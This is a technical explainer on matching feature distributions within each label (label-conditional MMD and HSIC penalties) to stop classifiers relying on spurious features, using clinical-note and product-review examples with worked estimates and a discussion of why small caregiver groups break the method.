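# Matching feature distributions within each label to remove spurious features, and why it fails on small groups

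## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Matching feature distributions within each label is a method for training classifiers, programs that assign a category to an input such as a text or an image. It addresses a common failure in which a classifier does well on data like its training data because it relies on an incidental property of the inputs, then does badly on data from elsewhere, where the property no longer goes with the same category. The method adds a term to the training objective that pushes the classifier's internal features, among examples of the same category, to have the same statistical distribution whatever the value of the incidental property. Researchers have tried it on product reviews and clinical notes, among other data.

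As a running example, suppose a hospital wants to predict from a clinical note whether the patient has a certain condition. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), Feder, Wald and colleagues describe how hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, each of whom has a writing style. Style therefore predicts the condition in the hospital's own records, and a classifier trained on those records may rely on it. At another hospital, where other people treat these patients, the same style may be unrelated to the condition or associated with its absence. *CausaLM* (2020) has a similar case, in which a classifier that relies on a doctor's verbose style could fail on a terse note with the same clinical content. More data would help only if it broke the association between style and condition. Feder and colleagues consider a dataset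 large enough to do that infeasible, partly because some conditions are rare and partly because of privacy.

The input X is the note. The label Y, which the classifier should predict, is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The nuisance variable Z is a recorded attribute that predictions should not depend on, here the caregiver or the hospital. When Z records where the data came from, it is often called the "environment". The representation φ(X) is the list of features that a neural network computes from X and uses to predict Y. A shortcut is a prediction rule that works in training only because Z correlates with Y there.

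*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two conditions for calling a correlation between Z and Y spurious: Z must be informative about both X and Y in the training data, and the dependence between Y and Z need not hold in general. We can measure whether the first condition holds, but the second requires a judgement about the world that no statistic computed on the training set can settle.

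The evidence that a note reveals its writer is weaker than the example suggests. In *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style*, Zhao, Alili and colleagues (2026) had ten clinicians summarise the same 30 patients, then prompted a large language model to judge whether two summaries had the same author. The best prompt was 73% accurate, and two others were just under 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. This is weak evidence of a recognisable style, though a network trained on thousands of notes would probably detect style better than a prompted general-purpose model. Hospitals are far easier to recognise, at least in images, as the cases below show.

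### A shortcut in a two-by-two table

Take 20,000 invented notes from two hospitals, A and B, with the hospital as the nuisance variable.

| | Condition (Y = 1) | No condition (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A group is the set of all examples that share a value of Z, so each row of the table is a group. A cell is the set of all examples that share both a value of Z and a label, so the table has four cells.

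A rule could ignore the clinical content and predict the condition whenever a note is written in hospital A's style. If the two house styles are easy to tell apart, this rule is right on 18,000 of the 20,000 notes, or 90%. It also scores 90% on new notes from the same two hospitals, so an ordinary held-out test set does not reveal that it relies on style. Suppose the best rule based on clinical content is right 85% of the time at any hospital. Training that only minimises error will then favour style over content, or mix the two. If the referral pattern later reverses, so that A has 1,000 patients with the condition and B has 9,000, the style rule's accuracy drops to 10% while the content rule's stays at 85%.

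Tables of real data can be nearly as lopsided. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 14,515 of 42,396 images from Mount Sinai and in 1,353 of 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A network could also identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time at both sites, so it could use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

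To test whether networks use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With 5% prevalence at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third system in Indiana. With 9.9% prevalence at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but only 0.641 on those from Indiana. The drop from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain because the Indiana data contained just 39 pneumonia cases. The large gain at the training hospitals, with no matching gain in Indiana, is much stronger evidence that the network used the shortcut.

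The same thing happens with text. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT to predict whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful, with the review's sentiment as the nuisance variable. Sentiment matched the label (positive with "helpful", negative with "unhelpful") in only 30% of the training reviews. On test data where it matched in 80% of reviews, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell below chance.

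Larger models with broader pretraining still have this problem. In pathology, developers pretrain large networks on unlabelled tissue slides and then build small classifiers on their features. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such networks. A simple classifier using the features of one of them, Phikon-v2, could predict the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found similar results for 20 networks. The centre could be predicted from their features with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over centres) between 0.91 and 1.00. When they trained simple classifiers on data with a stronger correlation between centre and label, performance fell further. It fell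 least for networks whose features were more similar between slides of the same tissue class than between slides from the same centre.

### Two ways to require independence

There are two natural ways to say that the features should not depend on the hospital. Marginal matching requires the distribution of φ(X) to be the same at every hospital, regardless of label:

φ(X) ⟂ Z

The symbol ⟂ means "is statistically independent of". Label-conditional matching requires the distribution to be the same at every hospital among notes with the same label:

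φ(X) ⟂ Z | Y

So the features of notes about patients with the condition should have the same distribution at every hospital, and so should the features of notes about patients without it. The distributions for the two labels can differ from each other by any amount.

The distinction matters because, on the data in the table, a perfect predictor whose only feature is the correct answer, φ(X) = Y, violates marginal independence. The feature equals 1 for 90% of notes at hospital A and 10% at hospital B. The same predictor satisfies label-conditional independence, because within each label the feature has the same distribution at both hospitals. Among patients with the condition it is 1 for all 9,000 notes from A and all 1,000 from B, and among the others it is 0 at both hospitals.

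The style rule fails both requirements. Among patients with the condition, it gives 1 for every note from A and 0 for every note from B.

Marginal matching limits accuracy to at most 60% on this table. A predictor that satisfies it must predict "condition" at the same rate r in both hospitals. The true rates are 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B, so the predictor's error rate is at least |0.9 − r| at A and at least |0.1 − r| at B. These two bounds sum to at least 0.8, and the hospitals are equally large, so the overall error is at least 40%. This does not make marginal matching wrong in general. Veitch and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the causal structure of the data, in particular on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

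### The training objective

Both requirements enter training in the same way, as a penalty added to the usual loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The prediction loss measures how badly the network predicts Y, and the penalty measures how far φ(X) is from the required independence. The user sets the penalty weight λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. A very large λ can produce a trivial solution, because a network that gives every note the same features satisfies both kinds of independence. Veitch and colleagues saw this when they set the penalty too high on a language-inference task. The classifier returned the same answer for all inputs, and accuracy in the worst cell fell to zero.

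They applied their penalty to the network's final prediction, whereas other methods apply it to the features φ(X). Matching φ(X) is the stronger requirement, because if the features satisfy the independence condition, so does any prediction computed from them, but the prediction can satisfy it even when the features don't.

A penalty on the difference between two distributions requires a way to measure that difference as a number, which kernels provide. A kernel is a function that takes two feature vectors and returns a similarity score. The common Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate the user chooses.

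The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses such scores to compare two samples. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two notes from hospital A, plus the average similarity between two notes from hospital B, minus twice the average similarity between a note from A and a note from B. If the two hospitals' features have the same distribution, a note from A resembles notes from B as much as it resembles other notes from A, and the squared MMD is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only in that case. With other kernels, it can be zero even when the distributions differ. For example, if the similarity score is the dot product of the two vectors, the MMD compares only the averages of the two samples.

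For a feature that is only ever 0 or 1, a very simple kernel will do, one that scores 1 when two values are equal and 0 when they are not. Applied to the two-hospital table, it gives these values:

| Predictor | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal | Squared MMD between hospitals, all notes | Squared MMD between hospitals, within each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 100% | 100% | 1.28 | 0 |
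| Style rule | 90% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Same answer for every note | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

For the perfect predictor, two notes from the same hospital agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two notes from different hospitals agree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. That gives 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 1.28, so a marginal penalty would push the network away from the perfect predictor. A label-conditional penalty, which sums the within-label values, penalises the style rule but not the perfect predictor. The last row is the trivial solution, which only the prediction loss penalises.

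MMD compares two samples at a time, which suits data from two hospitals. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also handles a nuisance variable Z that takes many values or is continuous, such as the patient's age. It uses one kernel for the features and another for Z. It measures whether pairs of notes with similar values of Z also tend to have similar features, after correcting for how similar each note is to the data as a whole. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the features and Z are independent. Computing it separately within each label gives a label-conditional penalty. Estimating MMD or HSIC from a finite batch of notes takes more care, and later sections give the formulas.

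### The same notes, split by caregiver

With thousands of notes in every cell, all these averages are easy to estimate. But the running example began with caregivers. Suppose 4,000 of them wrote the 20,000 notes, five each on average. The table now has 4,000 rows and 8,000 cells, and a few of its rows might look like this:

| Caregiver | Condition | No condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
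| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

Caregivers 2, 3, 4 and 6 are single-label groups, meaning that each caregiver's notes all have the same label. A singleton is a group or cell with exactly one example. Caregivers 3 and 6 are singleton groups. Caregiver 1 has notes with both labels, but the "no condition" cell is a singleton. Only caregiver 5 has at least two notes in each cell.

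Rows like these are common. Suppose every caregiver works at one hospital, writes exactly five notes, and sees that hospital's patients at random. The chance that all five notes carry the same label is then 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. Another 33% of caregivers have four notes with one label and one with the other. Only the remaining 8%, about 320 of 4,000 caregivers, have at least two notes with each label. In the example Feder and colleagues describe, caregivers see particular kinds of patient, which leaves more cells empty, and uneven workloads add singleton groups.

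Even a large archive can have this problem. Feder and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital with over 2 million notes by more than 3,500 professionals, an average of 571 notes per author. But the total includes nursing notes, radiology reports and many other types of notes, and the database covers 49,785 hospital admissions. If each admission had one discharge summary and 350 physicians shared the writing, they would average about 142 summaries each. A condition found in one patient in a hundred would then give each physician only one or two positive examples on average.

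The last term is overlap. As Veitch and colleagues define it, overlap holds when every nuisance value z that occurs with a label y also occurs with some other label y′, so even one single-label group violates it. The two-hospital table has overlap despite its strong correlation, but the caregiver table does not.

Overlap does not require data for every combination of group and label. De Jong and colleagues chose five medical centres and five cancer types for their tests, and 5 of the 25 combinations had no slides. Overlap held because every centre supplied at least three cancer types. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) sensibly advises people who collect data to make sure that confounders "vary across cases in every class", but this is a weaker property and does not guarantee overlap. If hospitals A and B supplied all the patients with the condition, and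 hospitals C and D all those without it, the hospital would vary within each class, but each hospital would have only one label.

Whether overlap holds can depend on how Z is recorded. De Jong and colleagues used slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with material from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in the archive stands for a combination of one institution and one cancer type. If the label is cancer type and Z is the site code, every group therefore contains only one label. Using the institution as Z instead merges several codes into one group, which restores overlap for the five centres that de Jong and colleagues picked.

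## Deciding whether to condition on the label

A hospital that worries about writing style wants predictions that would stay the same if only the style changed. Veitch and colleagues call this property counterfactual invariance. Write X(z) for the note that would exist if the nuisance variable had the value z and everything else were as it is. Counterfactual invariance then means that the predictor f gives the same output for every version of the note:

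f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

For a given patient, X(1) might be the note that caregiver 1 would write and X(2) the note that caregiver 2 would write. The records contain only one of these notes, so nobody can check the equation on ordinary data. But in the cases below, any predictor that satisfies the equation must also satisfy one of the two independence conditions, which involve only recorded quantities.

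To work out which condition follows, Veitch and colleagues split X into the part that Z affects and the part it doesn't. In a note, the caregiver affects the phrasing but not the patient's temperature. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the unaffected part. The right condition is therefore the one that this part satisfies in the training data, and that depends on how the input, the label and the nuisance variable came to be related.

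### Three causal cases

Theorem 3.2 in their paper covers three cases:

| Causal direction | Why Y and Z are correlated | Condition that follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | Label-conditional | An illness produces the symptoms in a note |
| Input causes label | Common cause | Marginal | Readers vote on a review after reading it, and the type of product affects both its sentiment and its votes |
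| Input causes label | Selection | Label-conditional | A website deletes most of the negative reviews that readers found unhelpful |

In the clinical example, the illness comes first and the note describes its effects. Hospital A has more patients with the condition, so fever is more common in its notes, which makes fever and hospital statistically dependent overall. But if a patient with the condition is as likely to have a fever at A as at B, and the same goes for patients without it, then fever is independent of the hospital within each label.

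For the second row of the table, suppose that half of the reviews of each product are well written. Book reviews are all positive and shoe reviews are all negative. Readers mark every well-written review as helpful, along with half of the badly written book reviews. Writing quality is then independent of sentiment overall, but among the helpful reviews, 67% of the positive ones and 100% of the negative ones are well written. A label-conditional penalty would therefore discourage the network from using writing quality, the feature it should use.

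Selection reverses this. Suppose readers of every product mark exactly the well-written half of reviews as helpful, but the website deletes nine in ten of the unhelpful negative reviews. Out of every 100 negative reviews, 50 well-written and 5 badly written reviews remain, so 91% are well written, compared with 50% of the positive reviews. But within each label, quality does not depend on sentiment. The theorem also assumes in this case that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that for a given Z, only the unaffected content helps to predict Y.

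Whether to condition on the label can depend on where the label came from, even for the same note. If the label is a laboratory result, the illness caused both the result and the symptoms in the note, so conditioning on the label is reasonable. If the label is a billing code that a clerk chose after reading the note, the note caused the label, so marginal matching may be right.

Both conditions have other names in other fields. In fairness research, where Z might be race or sex, marginal independence of the predictions is called "demographic parity" and label-conditional independence is called "equalized odds", which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. In domain adaptation, which transfers a classifier from one data source to another, label-conditional matching of features is called "conditional invariance". Gong and colleagues proposed a method for learning such features in 2016. In *On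 Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) credit that work and a 2013 paper by Zhang and colleagues with showing that one can correct for shifts within a label if they have a simple parametric form.

### Labels that are recorded differently in different groups

Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover the common problem of recorded labels being wrong more often in one group than in another. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) give the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime. The data include only reported and prosecuted crimes, and race may affect prosecution without affecting crime. They show that an invariant predictor then satisfies the marginal condition. Similarly, if hospitals A and B had equally ill patients but A recorded the diagnosis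 more readily, fever would be equally common at both hospitals overall, but not among patients with a recorded diagnosis.

A third condition, Y ⟂ Z | f(X), is known as calibration. It requires that the frequency of the label not depend on Z among inputs with the same prediction. It applies when people enter the dataset because of their inputs, as when a bank has repayment data only for the customers it attracted.

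Their experiment is useful because they knew both the causal structure and the invariant predictor. They took census data on income, added a simulated binary attribute Z that affected the inputs X, and biased the data in three ways. To get an invariant predictor, they trained a model on X and Z and averaged its predictions over both values of Z. The table shows how far that predictor was from satisfying each condition, with zero meaning it did so exactly.

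| Source of the bias | Marginal | Label-conditional | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the inputs | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the only gap close to zero is the one the theory predicts. On unbiased data, the invariant predictor was slightly more accurate than an ordinary one when the labels had errors (82.0% against 80.3%) and under selection on the label (86.6% against 85.7%). Under selection on the inputs, both scored 87.0%.

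### What the wrong condition costs

Exact marginal matching forces an error of at least 40% on the two-hospital table, which is one case of a general result. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under exact marginal independence, the error rates of two groups sum to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 0.8 for hospitals A and B. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference.

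A real penalty usually matches the features only partly. Zhao and colleagues have a weaker bound that covers this situation:

error at A + error at B ≥ ½ × (d(Y) − d(φ))²

Here d(Y) is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the label distributions at the two hospitals, and d(φ) is the same distance between their feature distributions. Both range from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The bound applies when d(φ) is no larger than d(Y). With base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, d(Y) is about 0.73, so perfect matching, where d(φ) = 0, gives a summed error of at least 0.27. If the penalty reduces d(φ) to only 0.36, the bound falls to 0.07. A weak marginal penalty may therefore do little damage, but the minimum summed error rises as the penalty brings the feature distributions closer together.

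Zhao and colleagues tested for this effect on three digit-recognition datasets with different digit frequencies. They trained a network with labels from one dataset while marginally matching the features of that dataset to those of another. Accuracy on the second dataset rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept improving. This fits the bound, though overfitting to the first dataset could produce a similar curve. They also constructed an example in which marginal matching fails even with equal base rates. If one source has no labels, the network can align one source's positives with the other's negatives, and every classifier using those features then has error rates on the two sources that sum to 1.

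Label-conditional matching has no such conflict with accuracy. The perfect predictor for the two-hospital table satisfies it, and Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that a perfect predictor does so for any base rates when the input determines the label. Matching also helps an imperfect classifier by giving it the same error rate within each label at every hospital. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of patients with the condition and raises a false alarm for 20% of the others. Its overall error is then 11% at A and 19% at B, and can't exceed 20% at any hospital where the matching still holds.

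However, marginal matching sometimes gives up accuracy that a user should not want. Veitch and colleagues created a common-cause version of the helpful-review task by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. In the training data, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful, so by Zhao and Gordon's bound, any predictor that satisfies the marginal condition is wrong at least 20% of the time. A predictor could do better only by using the difference in thresholds, which may not exist in other data.

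### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested whether the choice of condition matters in practice by fine-tuning BERT with each penalty at weights from 0 to 128. Their cleanest test used clothing reviews, with a rating of four or five stars as the positive label. They assigned Z by coin flip and marked it in the text by adding one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". They resampled the reviews so that Z matched the label 30% of the time. The rating shapes what the reviewer writes, so the label causes the input, and in that case the theory favours the label-conditional penalty.

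In this test the counterfactual note is available, because swapping the suffixes gives exactly the text that the other value of Z would have produced. The swap changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the label-conditional penalty, and in 2.8% with the marginal penalty at its best. On a test set of 3,699 reviews, that would be about 52 reviews against 104. The difference favours the theory, but both penalties worked fairly well on this measure. The stronger argument against the marginal penalty here is that it produced stable predicted probabilities only with a very large loss of accuracy.

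The remaining review experiments used real sentiment as the nuisance variable, with the star rating as a proxy for it. One task was predicting helpfulness, as described earlier, where the input caused the label. The other was predicting whether the product carried a "Clothing" tag, where the label caused the input. To imitate a change of sentiment, Veitch and colleagues swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than no penalty did.

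Veitch and colleagues also varied the strength of the association in the test data. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy when the association moved away from its training value, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training data. This is good evidence that the choice matters, but the test favoured the method because the researchers created the associations themselves, by subsampling or by setting thresholds, and so knew which case of the theorem applied. Swapping adjectives is also a crude way to change the sentiment of a review.

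Veitch and colleagues tested a naturally occurring association in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the label says whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a word like "not" are much more likely to be contradictions, so they used Z to indicate whether such a word was present. The dataset's writers received a label and wrote a second sentence to fit it, so the label caused the input. The label-conditional penalty substantially improved accuracy in the worst of the six cells formed by the label and Z, with only a small loss of overall accuracy. The marginal penalty gave no improvement over ordinary training in the worst cell. On this task, too large a penalty weight made the classifier give every input the same answer. Such a classifier is wrong on every example with a different label, so its worst-cell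 accuracy is zero, while its overall accuracy only partly reflects the failure.

### Nuisance features that the label depends on

Negation is an awkward nuisance variable. If the first sentence says that a price difference adds up over time and the second says that it "will not grow", deleting "not" should change the answer. A model therefore should not be counterfactually invariant to negation.

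Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to separate features like negation from irrelevant ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if someone replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. Negation has a high probability of necessity for the label "contradiction" but a low probability of sufficiency, so a classifier has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

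Label-conditional matching is less restrictive than counterfactual invariance here. A perfect classifier can use every "not" and still satisfy the condition, because its output is constant within each label. The gain on MNLI is therefore compatible with a classifier that uses negation properly. The penalty is riskier when it applies to φ(X), especially to features from an early layer, which may need to record whether a "not" is present so that later layers can combine it with other words.

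An experiment by Joshi and colleagues illustrates the danger using word overlap (the share of words that the two sentences have in common) instead of negation. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on data where overlap was independent of the label, then repeatedly deleted the directions in feature space from which a linear classifier could detect it. Accuracy on the hardest group had dropped sharply by the time they had removed most of this information, after around 300 rounds. Removing an irrelevant feature, a "!!" at the end of the sentence, had little effect. Their procedure deletes information regardless of the label, so it is only an indirect test of a label-conditional penalty. Still, a useful first check when choosing Z is whether a careful human would need it to get the label right.

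### Independence without invariance

Even if Z is truly irrelevant, a predictor can satisfy the right independence condition without being counterfactually invariant. Independence constrains only the distribution of predictions across patients, while invariance requires each patient's prediction to stay the same when Z changes. Suppose a predictor is right for half of the patients who have the medical condition, whichever of two caregivers writes the note. It could be right about the same half both times, or about one half when caregiver 1 writes and the other half when caregiver 2 writes. Independence holds in both cases, but in the second, changing the caregiver flips every prediction for these patients.

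Fawkes and Evans (2023) work this out for a binary output in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. If the output is 0 with probability p under both values of Z, the share of cases in which it stays the same when Z changes can be anywhere from |1 − 2p| to 1. At p = 0.5, that range is 0 to 1. They also prove more generally that no set of independence conditions bounds this share.

Accuracy does limit how often predictions flip, however. A flip requires an error under one caregiver or the other, so there can't be many flips if errors are rare. At p = 0.1, the predictor finds 90% of the patients with the condition under either caregiver, and at least 80% of its predictions for them stay the same when the caregiver changes. This assumes that the caregivers see comparable patients within each label.

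The reasoning also fails in the other direction when something other than the label links Z to the unaffected content, a limitation Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a specialist sees the most severe cases of a condition. A predictor that uses only severity would give the same answer whoever wrote the note, but its predictions would still differ between caregivers among patients with the same label. The penalty would then push the network to discard severity, which is legitimate clinical information.

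Fawkes and Evans also question how often useful invariant predictors exist. They prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs Z doesn't affect. If a caregiver's style affects every word of a note, only a constant prediction is invariant. But "almost all" is a mathematical statement about arbitrary models, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, if Z adds 2 to a whole number, it doesn't change whether the number is odd or even. Clinical facts that stay the same when a note is rephrased may be a similar exception, since people write notes to convey them.

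### Choosing the condition from data

Recent work has applied and extended the causal guidance without settling whether to condition on the label. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train reward models, networks that score a chatbot's responses by how much people would like them, with response length as one nuisance variable. They derive the marginal condition from their causal diagram, but they also test a version that matches separately among the responses people chose and those they rejected, which resembles conditioning on the label.

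*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tries to infer the condition from the data. The method computes HSIC-based penalties for marginal independence, label-conditional independence and Y ⟂ Z | φ(X), where Z is the environment. It gradually shifts weight to the condition that the network can satisfy most easily while still predicting well. Behnam and Wang report that it recovers the correct structure on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Unlike Theorem 3.2, they prescribe Y ⟂ Z | φ(X) instead of marginal matching in one of their two cases where the input causes the label and there is a hidden common cause.

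That prescription also has a problem with text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that if the true causes of the label are hidden, the best predictor can differ between environments even when the process that generates the label is the same in all of them. For example, a review's helpfulness may depend on its tone in the same way on every website, but the words that signal tone may vary.

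The condition that is easiest to satisfy may also not be the right one. In the helpful-review task, the marginal condition is correct, but satisfying it results in at least 20% error on the training data, so a method that looks for a condition with low training error could reject it. Behnam and Wang's guarantees also require environments that differ in several specific ways, which two or three hospitals may not provide. It is probably more reliable to choose by finding out whether a label came from a laboratory or from a clerk who read the note.

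## Computing the penalty when every cell is well filled

Suppose that Y and Z are both discrete and that every cell holds many examples, as in the two-hospital table. One training step with a label-conditional penalty then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of notes and compute the features φ(X) and the prediction for each note.
2. Compute the prediction loss over the whole batch.
3. Split the batch by label. Among the notes with the condition, measure the distance between hospital A's features and hospital B's, then do the same among the notes without it.
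4. Add the two distances, multiply the sum by λ and add the result to the prediction loss.
5. Change the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the total.

*Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data* (Goldstein, Puli and colleagues, 2022) gives this objective for a binary Z, with the squared MMD as the distance. With more than two hospitals, the user can sum the distances over all pairs. The penalty needs Z only during training, so the finished classifier also works on notes from an unknown hospital.

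Each batch, like the dataset as a whole, needs enough notes from every cell. Each rare cell of the two-hospital table holds 5% of the notes, so a random batch of 64 contains about three notes from it, and about one batch in six contains fewer than two. Larger batches help, as does drawing the same number of notes from every cell. But equal draws also remove the correlation between hospital and label from the batch, so the shortcut no longer lowers the prediction loss. A user who introduces the penalty and equal sampling together can't tell which one produced a gain.

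### Estimating the MMD from a batch

Take the notes in a batch that share one label, with features a₁, …, aₙ at hospital A and b₁, …, bₘ at hospital B. The simplest estimate of the squared MMD averages the similarity k over all pairs:

biased estimate = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The first two sums include the similarity of each note to itself, which makes notes from the same hospital look more alike than they are. The unbiased estimate leaves these self-pairs out:

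unbiased estimate = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + 1/(m(m − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Two notes per cell are too few in practice but enough for an example by hand. Let z = 0 stand for hospital A and z = 1 for hospital B, and suppose that the network computes a single feature. With the linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, the estimates are:

| Label | Features at A (z = 0) | Features at B (z = 1) | Biased | Unbiased |
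|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0 | −2, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Sum | | | 4 | 3.25 |

For label 1, the average product is (1 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.25 within hospital A, (9 + 12 + 12 + 16)/4 = 12.25 within hospital B, and (3 + 4 + 6 + 8)/4 = 5.25 between them. The biased estimate is 2.25 + 12.25 − 2 × 5.25 = 4, which is the squared difference between the two means, 1.5 and 3.5. Without the pairs that match an example with itself, the averages within the hospitals are 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 4 = 12, so the unbiased estimate is 2 + 12 − 10.5 = 3.5. With λ = 0.5, the penalty adds 2 to the prediction loss with the biased estimate and 1.625 with the unbiased one.

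A squared distance can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of it sometimes has to be. If two hospitals have exactly the same distribution, the true value is zero, yet two random samples from them will still differ a little. An estimate that never fell below zero would therefore be too high on average. With the linear kernel, the correction is simple:

unbiased = biased − s²(A)/n − s²(B)/m

Here s² is the sample variance of the feature at each hospital. For label 0, the variance is 0.5 at A and 0 at B, and the two means are equal, so the estimate is 0 − 0.25 − 0 = −0.25. It is better to keep negative estimates, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias and remove the penalty's gradient in those batches.

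Averaged over many batches, the biased estimate equals the true value plus each cell's variance divided by its size, so the network can lower it by squeezing each cell's features together even when the hospitals already match. With hundreds of notes per cell in the batch, this effect is small and the two estimates are nearly equal. A later section covers tiny cells, where the effect is large.

### Kernels and the scale of the features

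In the example, the linear kernel gives a biased estimate of zero for label 0 because the means agree, even though A's features are spread out and B's are identical to each other. A Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), gives about 0.04 for the same four notes when σ = 1.

The bandwidth σ determines which differences the Gaussian kernel can detect. If σ is much larger than the distances between features, the squared MMD is roughly the linear-kernel value divided by σ², so it again mostly compares the means. If σ is much smaller, every pair of different notes has a similarity near zero, and the unbiased estimate is near zero whether or not the hospitals match. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) uses a common default, the median distance between points. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical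 Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) instead mixes Gaussian kernels with bandwidths from 1/8 to 8.

A network can also reduce these penalties by shrinking its features, without removing any dependence. If it divides every feature by 10 and multiplies the weights of its last layer by 10, its predictions stay the same, but the linear-kernel MMD falls by a factor of 100. This rescaling also reduces the penalty for a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth, because it brings all the features close together. Adding a layer that standardises the features within each batch prevents this.

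### HSIC summed over labels

To estimate HSIC, take the n notes in the batch that have label y, from all hospitals. Let kᵢⱼ be the similarity between the features of notes i and j, and lᵢⱼ the similarity between their values of Z. The standard estimator, which Lopez and colleagues use, is

HSIC(y) = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ lᵢⱼ + (1/n⁴) (Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ)(Σᵢⱼ lᵢⱼ) − (2/n³) Σᵢ (Σⱼ kᵢⱼ)(Σⱼ lᵢⱼ)

and the label-conditional penalty is the sum of HSIC(y) over the labels. Like the first MMD estimate, it is biased upwards, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

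When Z is discrete, the natural choice is lᵢⱼ = 1 if two notes come from the same hospital and 0 otherwise. Lopez and colleagues prove that HSIC then reduces to a weighted sum of squared MMDs between hospitals. With two hospitals that supply shares p(A) and p(B) of the notes with label y, it is

HSIC(y) = 2 p(A)² p(B)² × MMD²

with the biased MMD estimate. (Their derivation omits the factor of 2, which makes no practical difference because λ can absorb it.) In the example both shares are one half, so the weight is 1/8 and the values are 4/8 = 0.5 for label 1 and 0 for label 0. With any number of hospitals, HSIC(y) is the sum over hospitals of p(z)² times the squared MMD between that hospital's features and the pooled features for the label.

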